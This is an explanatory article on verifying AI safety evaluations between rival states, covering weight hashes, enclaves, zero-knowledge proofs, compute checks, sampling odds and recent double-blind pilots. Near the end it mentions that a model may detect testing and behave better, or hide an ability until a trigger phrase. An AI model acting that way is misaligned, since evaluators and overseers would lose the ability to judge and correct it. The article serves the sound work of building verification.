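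*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that works without a computer. The warhead's owner exposes two films in advance with the negative image of a real warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspector chooses which box goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object under inspection. Radiation then adds a positive image to each negative, so a film behind a matching object comes out flat grey. The owner could prepare one film to match a fake, but half the time the inspector would put it behind the wrong object. The chance of getting away with this ten times in a row is less than one in 1,000.

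These ideas have had little practical use. Fear of leaks had kept states from authenticating warheads for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018). AI has one advantage over warheads because a model and a test are both data, so a computer can run the test on the model without anyone looking at either.

### The main methods

| Method | What it can prove | What leaks | What both sides must trust | Maturity |
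|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to weights | A model is the same one as before | Almost nothing | The mathematics, and that the developer committed to the right model | Routine |
| Secure computing environment | An agreed program ran on a given model and test | The result, and hints about size and speed | The chip's maker and the software | Pilots with real models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave a certain answer | Almost nothing about the weights | The mathematics and the proof software | Research prototypes |
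| Checks of training data or computing use | Sampled records match the developer's claims | The sampled records, and the size and timing of training runs | That the records are complete and no computers are hidden | Some parts exist |
| Human inspection | Whatever staff know or inspectors can see | Whatever inspectors notice | The inspectors, and the staff's freedom to speak | Long established in arms control |

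To make a cryptographic commitment, a developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The developer gives the string to the other side. When the developer later loads a model for a test, a computer can hash the file again and compare the strings. A match shows that the model is the same, but not whether it is safe.

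A developer can also commit to a large file by hashing it in small pieces, then reveal some of them later for checking. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies this to the calculations behind a model's answer. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. But the revealed pieces include some of the weights, so a rival would see a little more of the model with each check.

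A secure computing environment, or enclave, encrypts everything in a computer's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can use an enclave to run one party's test on the other's model. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. When the enclave starts, it hashes the software it is running and signs the hash. Each party checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the software it expected before sending in its encrypted model or test. The program runs only after both parties have approved it, and the enclave shuts down after releasing the result.

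The developer may also want to hide some of the code that runs the model. It can black out those parts if the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Enclaves can now run with fairly little loss of throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

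A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the developer converts each step of a calculation into equations, and the verifier checks them at a few random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cited 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters and called the overhead prohibitive.

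A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove how a 32-billion-parameter model had processed 4,096 tokens. The proof costs about six cents but takes more than 40 times as long as running the model. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for open-weight models.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it runs at about 111 tokens a second on one H100 with a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, which would be enough for a multiple-choice test. At that speed, 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes.

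Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model's calculation, whereas developers normally run their models with rounded decimals. This difference can change the words the model produces. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version produced the same next token as the original only 86.3 percent of the time. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes spot checks on the original calculation instead, but has produced full proofs only for small models.

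A more basic limitation for rivals is that zero-knowledge proofs hide the model from the evaluator but not the test from the developer, who has to run the questions through the model to produce the proof. The proofs would suit a public test, but keeping the test secret also requires an enclave or some other protection.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving that it produced a particular answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, a check on 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights. At that rate, checking 10 trillion training tokens would take about 80,000 years on the same hardware, so an inspector would have to check a sample.

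Checking computing use is cruder but more practical. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days. An inspector who found that the same chips had been busy for 60 days would ask what they did for the other 43 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes proposals to gather this kind of evidence with network traffic monitors and tamper-resistant enclosures. These methods would not detect a data centre the inspector didn't know about.

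*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. An engineer can report that managers skipped a test or kept a second model, which no hash would show. But a Chinese engineer who told an American inspector this could face prosecution under China's espionage law, and an American engineer would have to worry about confidentiality agreements. Inspectors also remember what they see, so their visits are hard to limit to one question.

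### A secret test on a secret model

Suppose an American evaluator has 500 secret questions about making pathogens, and a Chinese developer has an unreleased model. They agree that the model passes if it gives dangerous help on fewer than five questions. The test could then go like this:

1. The developer hashes its weights, the evaluator hashes its questions, and they exchange the two strings.
2. They start an enclave in a country both accept, perhaps Singapore, and each checks the signed hash of its software.
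3. Each sends in its encrypted file, and the enclave confirms that both files match the strings.
4. The model answers the questions, and a program that both sides have approved counts the dangerous answers.
5. The enclave releases a signed "pass" or "fail" and deletes everything else.

| Subject | What the American evaluator learns | What the Chinese developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
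| Questions | Nothing new | Their subject and number |
| Weights | Nothing beyond the hash | Nothing new |
| The model's answers | Nothing, unless people grade them | Nothing |
| Running time and memory | Roughly how large and fast the model is | Roughly how long the questions are |

Grading is the weak point because AI scorers make mistakes, as the safety institutes' joint tests showed. A program that wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe answers would flag about ten of the 500 from a perfectly safe model, and so would probably fail it. The evaluator's staff could grade the answers themselves, but they would then see how much the model knows about pathogens and any dangerous instructions it wrote.

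If the enclave reported only "fail", the developer also wouldn't know what to fix. The enclave could save an encrypted record of the test that can be opened only with keys from both sides. If the developer disputed the result, the two sides could agree to decrypt a few answers.

### How much a sample can show

Sampling lets an inspector check a few records instead of all of them. If a fraction *s* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

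1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If 1 percent of a developer's records are false, an inspector who checks one at random has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one. The chance that 300 such checks all turn up true records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is nearly the same whether the developer has 30,000 records, of which the inspector would see only 1 percent, or 30 million.

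The formula depends on several assumptions. The developer must commit to all its records before anyone chooses the sample, or it could correct the false ones afterwards. The choice must be random and outside the developer's control. The two sides could each pick a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal them and use their sum to select the records. The inspector must recognise any false record in the sample. The records must also be complete, because a sample cannot include a training run that the developer never recorded.

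Sampling often misses rare violations. If only 0.1 percent of records are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance. If one false record among 10,000 hides the only dangerous training run, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at showing that a developer usually follows a rule than at showing that it has never broken one.

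Retries are another danger. A developer who could secretly redraw any sample it disliked would have a 95 percent chance of escaping detection within about 60 attempts. To guard against up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song's system makes 315 checks, although it only aims to catch a provider that cheats on at least half of the computation. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would require 2,073 checks.

### What the pilots have shown

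In 2024, staff from the British AI safety institute and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, to run the first pilot test in an enclave. They used nothing secret. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Both sides could see the model's design. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing.

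In the 2026 pilots, AVERI, an American research institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute each evaluated a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts on content that is harmful in its local context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

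AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, which is acceptable between an American company and an American evaluator but might not be between rivals. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilots are evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe. The model also fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues leave tests on groups of machines to later work. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does.

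No Chinese organisation took part in these pilots, but some American officials are learning the method. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American AI safety institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep both the developer's model and the data owner's test private.

### Whose chips?

An enclave keeps data secret as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against the user. That was a reasonable assumption for Singapore and Google. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, as are the largest cloud companies outside China, so a Chinese developer would worry that the US government could order them to conspire. Americans would have the same worry about an enclave from Huawei.

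The developer could keep the machine in its own building and disconnect it from every network, so that a hidden flaw in the chip could not easily leak the weights. But this shifts the risk to the evaluator, because the developer's physical access to the machine gives it more ways to attack it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers have already broken into enclaves by several routes. The two sides would have to guard the room together during the test and perhaps destroy the memory afterwards.

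Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on enclaves from several manufacturers so that each party can rely on the result from one it trusts. This protects well against forged results but makes leaks more likely, since a single compromised enclave would reveal both the model and the test. Rivals could use the approach when the test is public and the model is open-weight, but then there is little left to protect.

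*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier for warhead inspections that uses only analog parts, because nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny structures in a modern digital chip. A large AI model cannot run on such simple hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem because they don't depend on who made the chip, which is a good reason to keep working on them despite the computation they require.

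### Backdoors in the tools

A flaw hidden in the checking software could turn a "fail" into a "pass" or copy out the weights. Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development as a defence, but it helps only if the enclave runs the same program that people inspected. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. American and Chinese engineers can each compile the code and compare their hashes with the one the enclave signs, so neither side has to take the other's word for which program is running.

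The Google pilot fell short of this standard. Some of Google's code stayed hidden and unchecked, outsiders couldn't reproduce parts of the software, and Google's own services signed the report on what was running. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement, but a Chinese institute should not, nor should an American one testing a model on Alibaba's cloud.

Even a fully open program runs on secret low-level code from the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same code, so it is hard to aim a flaw at one victim. This offers some reassurance about a dishonest cloud company but less about a state, which might accept a flaw in every chip if it could keep the flaw secret.

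American and Chinese engineers could build the first version together and try it on an open-weight model with a public test, so neither side would have anything to steal. The Joint Verification Experiment likewise let each side try its instruments before the treaty depended on them. The American and Chinese teams could then each attack the system and publish what they found. They would probably find most ordinary faults this way, though a government that discovered a very useful one would be tempted to keep it secret.

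### A different model, or the wrong test

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave as well. The enclave would load a model only if its hash matched that of the model that passed, and would send each user a signed receipt. Their prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The slow processors caused most of that gap, so the cost should be far lower on chips like the H100.

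Receipts protect people who use the official service, but they give no information about copies that the developer runs privately or gives to an army, which a rival would fear most. Finding those copies would take people willing to talk and checks on data centres. Developers also update their models often, and each update changes the hash, so a certificate would soon apply only to a version no longer in use. The two sides would need a rule for which changes require a new test.

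A correctly run test can also miss the danger. The software proves that the model got a certain score, but not that the questions were good or that the model showed its full ability. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or hide an ability until it receives a trigger phrase. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training the model to fail those particular ones. The evaluator could also ask for permission to train a copy inside the enclave to see whether hidden abilities appear, although this would need more computing power and more trust.

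Secrecy creates an opposite risk for the developer, because an evaluator could write a test that any Chinese model would fail. The developer could insist that the evaluator also give the same hidden questions to a few open-weight models from both countries. If an American model known to be dangerous passed and a harmless Chinese one failed, the developer would have good evidence that the test was rigged, without seeing the questions.
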